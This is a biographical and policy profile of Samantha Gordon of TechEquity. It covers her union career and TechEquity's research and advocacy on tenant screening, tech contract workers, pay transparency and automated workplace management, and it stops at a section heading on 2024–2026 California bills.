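# Samantha Gordon of TechEquity: career and views on AI policy

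## From union organizing to TechEquity

Samantha Gordon is a former union organizer who works on technology policy in California. At the end of 2020 she joined TechEquity Collaborative (TechEquity), a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on technology, work and housing. Her views are on record mainly because she speaks for TechEquity, which campaigns for state rules on automated decisions. She talks to reporters, signs letters to legislators and testifies before committees in Sacramento. Her entry in the news outlet CalMatters' database of California politics, *Samantha Gordon*, lists 25 testimonies, five of them on a single day in April 2026.

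An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps make, decisions about people. An employer might use one to rank job applicants and interview only those near the top. CalMatters reported in September 2025 that such a system can mark people down for reasons unrelated to job performance. LAist also ran the story, as *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. A landlord might buy a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent late, and reject the applicant because the score is low. In both cases a person may still approve the result, so a definition limited to fully automatic decisions would miss most of what worries TechEquity.

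It is harder to define how much the software must contribute to a decision, and each bill sets its own threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024), an analysis of one early bill, described tools that make a "consequential" decision or are "a controlling factor" in it. A consequential decision is one with a material effect on the necessities of life, such as housing, work or health care. That wording clearly covers a landlord who obeys the software's score, but it might not cover one who glances at the score and then reads the file.

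### Twelve years at the SEIU

Gordon spent more than twelve years at the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has about two million members. TechEquity described her work there when it announced her hiring. She trained local chapters in political education and in raising small donations. TechEquity credits this work with helping the SEIU become one of the largest political action committees in the country before *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts on independent election campaigning. That claim comes from her new employer, which did not separate her contribution from other people's. She held leadership roles in the union's presidential election work in Arizona in 2008 and in Florida in 2012. She also helped lead a national effort to put workers in charge of the union's campaigns and programs.

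She moved from the national union to SEIU Local 1000, its largest public-sector local, which represented 96,000 California state workers. She went there to change the culture of the statewide organizing program, and she also advised the local's elected leaders. By the time she left, she was a division executive director and ran three of the local's main departments: organizing, politics and communications.

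Almost none of this work involved technology. She had persuaded large numbers of people to give some time or a little money to a common cause, and TechEquity hired her to do the same with tech workers. Her first task was to recruit more of them and involve them more deeply. The union connection has stayed useful. In February 2025, SEIU California and TechEquity backed a joint effort to regulate automated decisions, which a legislator's office announced in the California State Assembly's *Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination* (2025).

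### Why she left union work

In a March 2022 interview with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, Gordon explained why she made the move (Hendrix 2022, *The Precarity of Tech's Shadow Workforce*). She said she had been a labor organizer for a long time and "was really interested in the ..." in workers' rights. She was also interested in the scale of the tech companies and what was going on inside them. She did not mention artificial intelligence as a reason.

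Later in the conversation, Gordon said that around 2010 and 2011 she had grown despondent about the power of workers in the United States. Her boss at the time, who had helped found the 9to5 union, told her, "As long as there's been work, workers will organize," and added that organizing takes many forms. Gordon says the remark has stayed with her. She grew up in Moline, Illinois, where the tractor maker John Deere has its headquarters, and she mentioned the town when Hendrix compared today's technology companies with the mill towns of the early labor movement.

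Her examples of those forms included the walkout by Google employees and the Alphabet Workers Union, a union at Google's parent company that fights over both pay and which governments Google should work for. She also named Timnit Gebru, a researcher on algorithmic bias who, Gordon said, left Google on ethical grounds; Coworker.org, which helps workers run campaigns online; and the Tech Workers Coalition. Her last example was TechEquity, whose role, she said, is to expose problems and describe a minimum standard that every employer should meet. She argued that the companies are so massive that all of these efforts are necessary for power to be "more equally balanced".

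The list is broad and groups together things that work differently. Employees can stop work by walking out, and a union can at least try to bargain, but a nonprofit that publishes a standard can do neither and needs a company to adopt the standard or a legislature to impose it. Gordon partly acknowledges this when she calls TechEquity's work "different". Still, the list explains how someone with her background could see a policy job as a continuation of organizing.

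### Her titles

TechEquity hired Gordon as senior vice president of advocacy and organizing. By her March 2022 interview with Hendrix, she was senior vice president of programs. She had been promoted again, to chief programs officer, by September 2022, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a pay transparency law and TechEquity Collaborative issued her statement on it under that title. CalMatters still called her a chief program officer in September 2025.

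The Office of Assemblymember Chris Ward's *Assemblymember Ward Reintroduces Legislation to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026) quotes Gordon under a new title, chief advocacy officer of TechEquity Action. The press release, which the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reposted, announced a bill against surveillance pricing, the practice of setting a customer's price from personal data about that customer. Gordon used the same title when she signed a letter to legislators on 18 March 2026, published as Consumer Reports and TechEquity Action's *Assembly Bill 2564* (2026). The letter is the latest dated evidence for any of her titles. TechEquity supports bills under the name TechEquity Action, and CalMatters' *TechEquity Collaborative*, another entry in the database, treats the two as related. It is unclear whether Gordon gave up the program post or holds both. Her author page, Tech Policy Press'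 *Samantha Gordon*, still lists her as senior vice president of programs, a post she had left by the autumn of 2022.

### TechEquity and its two levers

Before founding TechEquity, Catherine Bracy ran the Obama campaign's technology field office in San Francisco in 2012 and then built up a volunteer network at Code for America, a civic technology nonprofit, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's speaker biography, *Catherine Bracy*. TechEquity's *Who We Are* gives the organization's founding year as 2016, but TechEquity Collaborative's *2024-2026 Strategic Plan* (2023) gives it as 2017.

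The 2016 elections had made many tech workers newly aware of their political influence, and Bracy's group originally wanted to direct that energy toward their employers' effect on the cost of living in the Bay Area, so it began with housing. By its own count, it mobilized more than 7,000 tech workers, and it co-sponsored the Tenant Protection Act of 2019, a California law that limits rent increases and evictions. It then took up labor issues because, Gordon told Hendrix, it makes little sense to ask whether people can afford their homes without asking what kind of jobs they have.

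When tech workers moved away from the Bay Area during the pandemic, TechEquity used the pause to look beyond tech companies' physical presence to how they treat their own workers and how their products affect everyone else. Gordon joined during this shift. In her first full year, according to TechEquity's *2021 Annual Report*, the organization launched a study of contract workers, the Tech, Bias, and Housing Initiative to examine housing technology, and a guide for companies willing to hire people returning from prison.

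In March 2022, Gordon said TechEquity worked through both public policy and voluntary change by companies. If a company says it wants to do the right thing, TechEquity tries to hold it to that, which she said can improve people's lives "overnight quicker than laws can". Voluntary change is appealing because a bill takes at least a season in Sacramento and may not pass. This approach had an early success when the company Blend adopted the hiring guide.

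TechEquity's attempt to change companies through voluntary standards did not work well. It wrote one standard for companies that use contract workers and another for "proptech" companies, which sell technology for the property market, and it met with dozens of proptech companies. In its November 2023 strategic plan, TechEquity Collaborative reported that companies "agreed in principle but ultimately were unwilling to make changes". It concluded that the way to change companies' behavior was to change the conditions under which they all operate, through public opinion and regulation. The voluntary standards would stay available for companies that needed help once the rules had changed. The organization's mission also changed, from mobilizing tech workers and companies in 2021 to raising public consciousness and advocating for change in 2023.

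All this happened within twenty months of Gordon's description of the two levers. The plan names no author, so the change of mind can be attributed only to the organization, but Gordon's later remarks are consistent with it. In September 2025 she told CalMatters that "poll after poll" showed Americans wanted strong laws on AI and found voluntary protections insufficient.

### Tenant screening

TechEquity describes itself as an advocacy group that also does research, and its study of tenant screening shows the benefits and risks of combining the two. The organization had chosen the subject by April 2023, when it published *Tech, Bias, and Housing Initiative* (TechEquity Collaborative, 2023), a summary of its first year of work on housing technology. It published the full study, *Screened Out of Housing* (TechEquity, 2024), in July 2024.

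Landlords have always checked applicants. Traditionally a screening company sent over the raw material, such as a credit report, an eviction history and any criminal record, and the landlord read it and decided. Now many companies process the records themselves and deliver a risk score or a recommendation to accept or decline. Some go further and predict behavior. A sample report from a company called Naborly rated an applicant's risk of late payment, property damage, early departure and eviction, without making clear what data lay behind the ratings. If such a model happened to treat single mothers with young sons as likely to damage property, that could be illegal discrimination by family status, and neither the landlord nor the mother would have any way of knowing. (The example is TechEquity's own and hypothetical.)

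To find out how landlords use these products, TechEquity and Wonyoung So, a doctoral candidate at MIT, surveyed about 400 landlords and more than 1,000 renters in California. About 37% of the landlords said they followed the screening company's score or recommendation without further review, while 60% said they looked at each case. About 38% received only a score or only a recommendation, without the underlying records. One landlord in five received predictions about the applicant's behavior. Only 3% of renters could name the company that had screened them, and another 76% named their landlord or property manager instead.

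That last result is the most useful in the study. A right to correct a false record does little for people who do not know who holds the record, so the result is a good argument for the disclosure rules that TechEquity wants.

Other findings have weaker support. TechEquity reports that almost two-thirds of landlords received an "AI-generated" score or recommendation, but this appears to include everyone who received more than raw records. The survey question asked about scores and recommendations without mentioning AI, and a simple formula can produce a score without AI. The claim that AI screening affects vulnerable renters most rests on small differences. Landlords with one to four units made up 57% of the sample and 62% of those who followed recommendations outright. The second group had only about 150 landlords, so a five-point difference could easily be chance.

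The study is inconsistent on race. Black and Latinx renters reported far fewer successful applications than white renters, even after an adjustment for income. The opening summary states that the research establishes no causal link between automated screening and such disparities, but a later passage says the surveys "add evidence that housing AI is exacerbating rental disparities". The surveys can hardly support that claim, because nearly all the renters could not say who had screened them, let alone with what software.

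TechEquity repeated the survey in Georgia and North Carolina, with 600 tenants and 100 landlords in each state. The results resembled California's, but TechEquity (2025) cautioned that the samples were modest and that the question needed more research.

Gordon has no documented role in any of this. The main text of the California study credits TechEquity and So and does not mention her. When the Silicon Valley housing group SV@Home held an online event on the findings in December 2024, Hannah Holloway, TechEquity's vice president of housing programs, spoke for the organization. The housing research presumably came under Gordon, since she was chief program officer in those years.

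## Contract workers in technology and the 2022 pay transparency law

TechEquity's research on contract workers grew out of a campaign by Silicon Valley Rising, a coalition that was organizing the bus drivers, cafeteria staff and maintenance crews on technology campuses. Many of these workers lacked a living wage or benefits. Chris Benner and Kyle Neering of UC Santa Cruz had documented that companies in the region typically contract out such jobs. TechEquity worked with the coalition on a contracting standard and asked tech companies to commit to it. Gordon told Hendrix that other contract workers then began to call. They sat beside direct employees and did similar work, but they had no days off, no benefits and no guarantee that their contracts would last.

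Bracy had been hearing the same stories, and in 2021 TechEquity launched the Contract Worker Disparity Project to study them. Gordon credited Hannah Holloway, then senior policy manager, with leading "a ton of this work". The endnotes to TechEquity Collaborative's *Responsible Contracting Standard* (2022) list Holloway as author of the project's first two papers. Gordon's own role is clearer in the later work of explaining the findings publicly and promoting a bill based on them.

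TechEquity uses "contract worker" to mean anyone who does daily work for a technology company but is employed by a third party, such as a staffing agency, vendor or payroll company. The term covers janitors as well as software engineers. Gordon distinguished contract work from gig work because the agency hires the contract worker.

### Dual management

Gordon calls the arrangement "dual management". A staffing agency recruits the worker, puts them on its payroll and handles their benefits. The worker reports to someone at the technology company who assigns tasks, sets hours and gives feedback, but who is not officially the worker's manager. A worker who wants a raise has to ask the agency, which has no connection to the daily work.

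The technology company also decides whether to renew the contract, often for three months at a time, so it can drop a worker without firing them. Many workers avoid reporting harassment or asking awkward questions about pay, since that could annoy the people who will soon decide whether their jobs continue.

Companies have a legal reason for splitting the job this way. If two businesses share control over a worker's pay, schedule or duties, the law may treat them as joint employers, and both are then liable for labor law violations. TechEquity Collaborative's *Contract Working Conditions in Tech*, the project's first paper, traces the industry's caution to a lawsuit by long-serving "temporary" workers at Microsoft, which the company settled in 2000. Companies have since kept contract workers separate, for instance by excluding them from internal files and staff meetings. Some have stopped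 putting them on the same teams as direct employees, according to TechEquity Collaborative's *A Broken Career Ladder*. This separation protects the company, but it makes the job harder and gives the worker few chances to impress anyone who could offer a permanent post.

Shannon Wait, whom Hendrix interviewed alongside Gordon, had worked under this system at a Google data center. Her employer, the subcontractor Modis, renewed her contract every three months. She said Google required such workers to leave for six months after two years before they could start again. At Christmas 2020 she found a colleague crying at her workstation. The woman's contract ended on 1 January, nobody had told her whether it would continue, and she had decided not to buy her three children presents.

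Wait joined the Alphabet Workers Union, criticized the two-tier workforce on Facebook, and was then suspended. She and the union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board. Google and Modis settled and had to post a notice that workers may discuss their pay and join a union.

Gordon's account of why workers stay silent is persuasive even without statistics, because it follows from what each party controls. Some survey evidence also supports it. In a survey by Project Include, a nonprofit that promotes diversity in tech, 29% of contract workers felt they had company support to call out harassment or harm, compared with 55% of direct employees. Project Include and TechEquity Collaborative reported both figures in their October 2021 paper, *Separate and Unequal*.

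### The survey and its numbers

TechEquity interviewed 30 contract workers and surveyed about 800. It published its findings in early 2022, and the main numbers reappear in TechEquity Collaborative's *Comment on Workplace Surveillance and Automated Management* (2023), a federal filing that carries Gordon's name. (The filing's main subject is software that rates or pays workers, which some of the interviewees had described.)

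TechEquity found at least some of its respondents by open invitation. TechEquity Collaborative's *Announcing the Contract Worker Disparity Project* asked contract workers whether they had "a story to tell". Its web page about one Google contractor's experience, *Chang Fuerte Speaks Out*, invited readers to fill in the anonymous survey and help "shed light on the disparities". People with a grievance have more reason to respond than people who are content. The survey can therefore show that certain practices exist, and the interviews can show how they work, but neither can establish how common they are, even with a larger sample recruited in the same way.

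People of color made up 44% of the contractors in the survey, compared with 31% of the direct workforce. The 31% probably comes from a 2014 report by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which put the tech workforce at 68.5% white. The joint paper used that report as its baseline. If so, TechEquity compared volunteers in 2021 with a national count from years earlier. The gap may well be real, but part of it could come from changes in the workforce over those years or from where the respondents lived.

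The figures on gender are less certain. In early results, 60% of respondents were women, compared with 36% of tech employees in the 2014 report. But Trusaic (2023), which sells pay-equity software, worked with the data firm Revelio Labs and found that men dominate the contingent tech workforce. Like TechEquity, it found that contingent workers earn less on average.

The figures on how many contractors get permanent jobs conflict. According to the 2023 filing, 41% of contractors of color never converted to direct employment, compared with 31% of white contractors, which would mean that most people in both groups eventually got a permanent job. But in *A Broken Career Ladder*, which drew on 25 interviews and 170 other first-hand accounts, TechEquity Collaborative reported that 77% did not convert. The percentages may have different bases. For example, one set may leave out workers still on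 contract.

In the MacArthur Foundation's *Safeguards for Tech's Shadow Workforce*, a profile of TechEquity by one of its funders, Gordon said that many people take contract jobs because they see them as the only way to "get a foot in the door", but that in most cases this hope is unfounded. The 77% figure supports her claim, but the later figures do not.

Of the respondents, 33% received no benefits. The filing compares this with the "just 23%" of private-industry workers who lack paid vacation or sick leave, which is a different measure. Someone without paid leave may still have health insurance, so having no benefits is the stricter condition, and the comparison may understate the contractors' disadvantage. The comparison group is also wrong because it covers all private industry, while TechEquity's claim was about direct tech workers.

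In her May 2022 article *Shining a Light on Tech's Shadow Workforce*, Gordon reports that 75% of the software developers in the survey were in the bottom quarter of earnings for their profession. The comparison uses a general benchmark for developers and does not adjust for experience or location. It therefore cannot show that two people with the same job at the same company earned different amounts, which is what Gordon means by "unequal pay for equal work".

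Gordon acknowledged part of the problem. She described the survey to Hendrix as the largest of its kind in tech, but said about its findings on race and gender, "we need more data on this". She also wrote in her article that there was "little to no analyzable and comparative data" on the disparities.

### A standard for companies

TechEquity published the Responsible Contracting Standard in January 2022, before it had a law to cite. Much of the standard concerns the contract between the technology company and the agency. Agencies often quote only a flat hourly rate, so the company doesn't see how the money is divided between the worker and the agency. TechEquity asks companies to demand an itemized bid and to require a living wage and health coverage equivalent to that of direct staff. It also recommends a confidential complaint process, ideally with an outside investigator, and an annual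 audit of each agency. TechEquity says contract workers should be able to see internal job boards and name the technology company on their résumés.

These proposals address the weak points of dual management, but they conflict with the reason it exists. A company that dictates an agency's wages and benefits takes more control over the terms of employment, which brings it closer to being a joint employer. *Inside Tech's Shadow Workforce* (2024) reports that TechEquity, after contacting hundreds of companies, found only one that had voluntarily changed its practices in line with the standard, and the risk of joint employment may help explain why.

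### Senate Bill 1162

Good data on contract workers was lacking, but a legislature could require employers to report it. California already required private companies with at least 100 employees to report pay by sex, race and ethnicity to the state. Gordon told Hendrix that staffing agencies had successfully lobbied to be exempt from this and every other public reporting system. In 2022 TechEquity co-sponsored Senator Monique Limón's Senate Bill 1162, the Pay Transparency for Pay Equity Act. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), another co-sponsor, had done similar research. For *Temps in Tech*, NELP and a partner group informally polled temporary workers at large tech companies, and 31 of 37 said they were treated worse than permanent staff.

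As Gordon described the bill in March 2022, it would do three main things:

- end the exemption for staffing agencies
- make each company's pay report public
- require employers to put a salary range in job advertisements and to tell existing staff about chances for promotion

The second provision mattered most to her argument. She said that companies, workers and the public could not make "smarter decisions" until they knew where the pay gaps were.

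Employers disliked that provision in particular. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that publishing broad and unreliable pay data would encourage lawsuits. The objection has some force, because a report that groups many different jobs into one category can show a pay gap between men and women even where everyone in the same job earns the same. Gordon's own evidence had this weakness. She cited state figures showing that women and Black and brown workers were overrepresented among people earning under $30,000 and underrepresented above $130,000, and said the evidence "really couldn't be more clear". Those figures show that pay is unequal across the workforce, but not why. Still, a rough figure can help workers and regulators decide where to look more closely, and a company with a good explanation could publish it alongside the number.

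Newsom signed the bill on 27 September 2022, and TechEquity's *2022 Annual Report* presents it as a result of the project's findings. By then legislators had removed the requirements to announce promotions and to publish company reports. The state receives each company's figures but may publish only totals that do not identify a business. Legislators kept the salary range requirement, and employers with 15 or more employees must now include the ranges in job advertisements.

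The reporting rule for contract workers also survived, though not in the form Gordon described. A company that uses at least 100 workers from labor contractors in a year must file a separate report on them and name the contractors, which have to supply the data. This may be more useful than just ending an exemption. Federal labor statistics record such workers under the agency that employs them, not the industry they work in, as TechEquity Collaborative had complained, whereas a report filed by the technology company links them to the business they serve. But the public cannot see these reports, so a contract worker at Google still cannot look up how the pay of Google's contractors compares with that of its own staff.

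Employers also defend contract work itself, saying it gives companies quick access to skills and workers flexibility. A short contract can help someone through a gap between jobs. TechEquity replied in its first paper that few of the people it interviewed thought of their roles as temporary, and most hoped to have their contracts extended until a permanent job came up. Wait told Hendrix that she laughs at the word "flexibility" because she never had a vacation in two years at Google.

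### Layoffs and the work behind AI

TechEquity next turned to job losses. In November 2022 Melissa Ingle, a contract data scientist at Twitter, learned from a phone alert that she had lost access to the company's systems. She received no notice or severance. TechEquity backed the Protect Laid-Off Workers Act, a bill to extend California's layoff protections to contract workers and, according to the MacArthur Foundation, give them 90 days' notice. The legislature passed it in 2023 as Assembly Bill 1356, with the notice period cut to 75 days, and Newsom vetoed it that October.

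At the end of 2023, TechEquity interviewed another 48 current and former contract workers. It argued in its 2024 update that AI was hurting contract workers in two ways. Companies were cutting contract jobs that software could do, as the language-learning company Duolingo did when it dropped 10% of its contractors. AI was also creating worse-paid jobs in content moderation and in preparing training data. One senior writer said her workload doubled when her client moved the other writers on her team to its generative AI tool, but she got only 50% more time.

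Three-quarters of these interviewees would recommend contract work only if there was no other option. In the earlier research, nearly everyone would have recommended it, with caveats. TechEquity concluded that "contract jobs are getting worse". That is plausible after two years of mass layoffs, but the evidence is a comparison of attitudes in two small groups of different people. TechEquity has also offered paid interviews to people who had already sent in a story, which would again favor those with something to report.

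TechEquity studied data workers more closely in 2025 with the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA). Data workers label examples, rate chatbot answers and test models for harmful output. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year from the data job alone. More than half of the respondents had at least one other job, and about a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

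The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. The introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* stated that the results would inform policy and support groups "working to build worker power". Recruiting this way is reasonable when workers are scattered across 28 vendors, but the resulting sample cannot support the claim that poor conditions are "widespread" in American data work. Of those who gave their race, 80% were white, a much higher share than in the first survey. The two surveys covered different jobs, so both results could be accurate, but the difference is a reason not to treat either sample as representative of contract work in general.

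The data workers also gave the flexibility argument more support than Wait did. Many valued working from home at hours they chose, and 34% reported a disability. Several said they wanted to keep the job if the pay and conditions improved. A technology company could, however, offer remote work and a choice of hours to its own employees.

Bracy, rather than Gordon, spoke for TechEquity when the findings came out that September. She said in the Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) that exploitation in tech was not new, and that AI had changed "the scale at which technology fragments and obscures work".

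## The 2023 case for limits on automated management

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how employers use software to watch and manage workers. OSTP's *Request for Information; Automated Worker Surveillance and Management* (2023) covered how common the systems were, why employers used them and how they affected workers' rights, health and safety. TechEquity replied on 24 June with a 15-page comment.

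The comment is the fullest statement of this position under Gordon's name, but it is an institutional document that uses "we" throughout and draws on research by other TechEquity staff, so it is unclear how much of the wording is hers. TechEquity also endorsed a separate comment by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. CDT (2023) also lists the SEIU, Gordon's former union, as a signer.

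TechEquity took its main term, "electronic surveillance and automated management", from CDT. The term means collecting data on workers remotely and using it to make decisions about them, with or without a person involved. TechEquity argued that this is most harmful in a "fissured workplace", David Weil's phrase, from his 2014 book of that name, for work that a company still controls closely but has moved to contractors, agencies or franchises.

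### How the harm arises

The argument begins with software that accepts or rejects people's work. One of TechEquity's interviewees did transcription to train an AI system and had to submit the finished files, about 600 for an hour's work, one at a time through another company's application. Sometimes the application rejected files with a vague error message or had no record of receiving them. The worker described losing 500 at once, which meant about 50 minutes of unpaid work. The only remedy was to "do it again", so even if the second attempt went through, the worker would have spent about 100 minutes on work that paid for 50.

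The worker could screenshot every submission as proof, but that time was unpaid too. Even at three seconds each, 600 screenshots would take half an hour. The worker was an agency employee, not a freelancer, so wage and hour laws applied. TechEquity Collaborative argued that such pay practices could violate the federal Fair Labor Standards Act or California's labor code, but cited no ruling against them.

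Another problem is that workers cannot see the standard they are judged by. Another interviewee, who rated items and billed by the hour, said the company compared each person's pace with that of co-workers. If the average was 200 tasks an hour and this worker managed 150, the worker would get a warning by email. At that pace, the worker would bill four hours for 600 tasks, compared with three hours at the average pace. Workers could not check the average, and nobody told them what pace was acceptable or when a slow pace would cost them money.

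A company that pays remote workers by the hour has good reason to check the hours they bill. But the average pace is a poor test, because some people will always fall below it, including those who are careful or get harder tasks. The average can also rise if workers who fear another warning underbill. A worker may bill three hours for four hours' work, which makes everyone else look slower.

A worker who wants an explanation may find that nobody can give one. Because two companies are involved, the agency can easily blame the client's software, and the client can easily reply that the worker is the agency's employee. The published testimony does not show both companies doing this, but one worker reported that managers said they didn't know what was wrong or couldn't get the information. Others wrote to a generic email address and waited three days for an answer or never got one.

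Complaining is also risky. The terms for renewal are often in a contract between the agency and the technology company that the worker never sees. Some interviewees could not tell how many other people were on their project, so they were unlikely to find out whether colleagues had the same problem. One had done hourly work at minimum wage for an agency whose only client was a large technology company. After a layoff, the agency offered the same type of work through a freelance website, paid by the piece.

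The interviewees did not object to all automation. One found the software's pop-up corrections "really helpful", because there was no other guidance.

### Ten recommendations

TechEquity asked the federal government to regulate these systems and to ban some of them. It made ten recommendations, which fall into seven groups. (An impact assessment is a documented review of the harm a system might do.)

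| Area | What TechEquity recommended |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Allow employers to collect only data that is strictly necessary for the job or for a valid business purpose |
| Bans | Ban unproven or high-risk technologies, such as facial recognition and software that predicts behavior unrelated to the job; ban decisions on pay, promotion, discipline or layoffs by software alone |
| Notice and explanation | Require employers to tell workers about data collection, monitoring and algorithms before using them; require them to explain how the systems can affect employment decisions |
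| Access and correction | Let workers see and correct their data |
| Assessment | Require reviews for discriminatory effects before a system is in use and periodically afterward; require employers to submit impact assessments to government agencies |
| Worker participation | Involve the people affected in designing, applying and enforcing the rules |
| Public registry | List the systems in use at private and public workplaces, with their impact assessments and any investigations of complaints |

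The first ban would require employers to give up facial recognition, while the second would let them keep their software but not let it decide alone. The company in the rating example could still count tasks and notice that someone was slow, but a person would have to look into it before cutting that worker's pay. How much this helps depends on the reviewer, since TechEquity did not define an adequate review. A supervisor who approves every flagged case within seconds would arguably satisfy the rule without changing any outcomes.

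More surprisingly, the list gives duties to "employers" without specifying whether that means the agency or the technology company, although the whole comment is about workers who answer to both.

### Assembly Bill 1651

In 2022, TechEquity had joined unions and social justice groups in backing a more detailed proposal, Assemblymember Ash Kalra's Assembly Bill 1651, the Workplace Technology Accountability Act. The amended text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1651* (2022) filled both gaps. It defined an employer as anyone who controlled pay, hours or access to work, including labor contractors, so the agency and the technology company would both have had duties. An employer would also have shared liability for its software vendor's violations.

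The bill also defined human review as a check by someone with enough authority, time and expertise to compare the software's output with other evidence, such as a supervisor's records or co-workers' views. If the reviewer could not confirm the output, the employer could not have used it to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss anyone. The list did not include pay decisions, so the worker who lost 50 minutes would have had to rely on the right to correct data. The employer would have had to investigate the disputed record and could not have based decisions on it in the meantime.

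Other provisions limited monitoring to what was "strictly necessary" for a set of approved purposes and banned monitoring workers off duty. Employers could not have used emotion recognition, or fed customer ratings into software that helps make employment decisions. An independent assessor would have written the impact assessments and invited anonymous comments from workers, and the state labor agency could have blocked a system after reviewing its assessment. Penalties would have reached $20,000 per violation.

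Supporters wrote to legislators that the bill's goal was not "to stop the use of technology or to block innovation", and that technology had made some of their members' jobs safer. The bill could still have slowed innovation, depending on the cost of its notices, assessments and reviews. The passage TechEquity quoted from the letter includes no estimate of that cost.

The California Chamber of Commerce thought the cost would be very high and detailed its objections in CalChamber (2022). Some are weak when compared with the bill's text. The Chamber warned that employers might have to delete emails that could prove sexual harassment, but the bill allowed them to keep data needed to comply with employment law or protect workers' safety. The Chamber also said that every company would need the labor agency's approval for its systems, which could take months or years. For most systems, an employer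 only had to submit its assessments and could then go ahead unless the agency objected. The Chamber's objection was stronger for software that tracks productivity, which did need a safety review first.

The Chamber had a stronger argument about cases where the only evidence comes from a machine. If a delivery driver speeds through a school zone, the tracking device's data may be the only record of it, and the bill would have barred the employer from disciplining the driver on that record alone. The bill exempted evidence of crime, but only if the employer had confirmed it independently, so the exemption would not have helped much.

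The bill passed the Assembly's labor committee on 20 April 2022 by five votes to two, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. Kalra withdrew it six days later, before its hearing in the privacy committee, saying in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2022) that the issue "requires more time for further engagement". The Chamber had labeled the bill a "job killer" less than a week earlier, but Kalra did not give that as a reason. A year later, TechEquity still recommended the bill as a "pathway forward" without mentioning that it had failed. In 2026, California legislators returned to part of the idea with a bill on discipline and dismissal by software, analyzed in the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026).

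### How strong is the evidence?

The testimony, like the rest of TechEquity's research on contract workers, can show that a harm exists but not how common it is. TechEquity did not say how many interviewees had lost pay or received warnings. The testimony is specific enough to be credible, but TechEquity withheld the names of workers and companies to protect the workers from retaliation, so outsiders cannot check the payroll records or ask the companies for their side.

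The claim that fissured workplaces make things worse is plausible, but the interviews cannot establish it. Doing so would require comparing contract workers with direct employees managed by the same software.

When Kalra introduced his bill, nobody knew how common such systems were in California, because employers did not have to report them. Annette Bernhardt of UC Berkeley's Labor Center told CalMatters (2022) that this lack of knowledge was "a very telling symptom of the problem". National surveys have since provided some data. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a representative survey of 1,273 American workers in 2024. About 69% reported electronic monitoring, 37% said their employer monitored their productivity, and 40% had schedules or tasks set at least partly by automated tools. In a larger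 survey in early 2025, about 42% of employees reported some electronic monitoring of their performance. Another 17% weren't sure whether they were monitored, which supports TechEquity's case for requiring notice.

Managers report even wider use. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed managers in six of them for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the United States, 90% said their firms provided at least one tool that automates or supports a manager's tasks, and 76% said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools listed. These figures are not directly comparable with the workers' answers, because managers were describing their whole firm and workers only their own jobs.

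Automated management is therefore common in the United States. But a worker whose employer only has cameras at work could count toward the 69%, and none of these figures measures how often software wrongly withholds pay. The closest evidence is the 2025 survey of data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Among respondents who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. That makes the earlier testimony more believable, though this sample was not representative either.

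The managers in the OECD study provide better support for one part of the argument. They thought the tools often improved their decisions, but they complained that accountability was unclear and said they could not easily follow the tools' logic. TechEquity's interviewees heard similar things from their own managers, but the OECD's evidence comes from people with no obvious grievance.

Research on workers' health is more mixed. *Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 122 studies. Thirteen found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury, for instance through sensors that detect unsafe behavior, and four found that it can increase the risk. The effect seems to depend largely on whether employers monitor for safety or for speed, which favors rules on particular uses over a general ban. Seven of the 11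 organizations GAO interviewed warned that productivity benchmarks may not represent the whole workforce, for example because the sample includes too few older or disabled workers. The 200-task average could have the same flaw.

Unions have won some of these protections without new laws. In a 2025 survey of 1,634 union members, Equitable Growth found that 38% reported a contract provision on automated management or surveillance. Provisions on notice were the most common, and provisions on access to the data were the least common. Bargaining is harder for people who cannot easily talk to one another. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate AI output for Google, banned the use of social channels during working hours soon after a survey circulated, which stopped most conversations about organizing.

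### What became of the federal inquiry

The White House promised in *Hearing from the American People* (2023) to use the responses to inform new policy. GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024) summarized the 217 comments OSTP received. The 211 commenters included 91 workers, 12 unions and ten trade associations. Forty-five complained that employers were not open about their monitoring. Sixteen said that surveillance raised productivity, while nine said that it lowered it.

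In October 2024 the Department of Labor published best practices for employers that use AI to monitor workers. It advised them to keep people in charge of the tools, tell workers what data they collect and provide a way to correct data used in important decisions. TechEquity had asked for much the same, but as binding rules. There is no evidence that its comment influenced the department.

The guidance did not outlast the change of administration. GAO reported that the department had taken the best practices off its website by January 2025. In February, the National Labor Relations Board's acting general counsel rescinded a memo on how surveillance can interfere with organizing. In May, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on surveillance-based scores for workers. OSTP published the comments in 2024, but they were no longer on its website by July 2025.

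## California bills on automated decisions, 2024 to 2026

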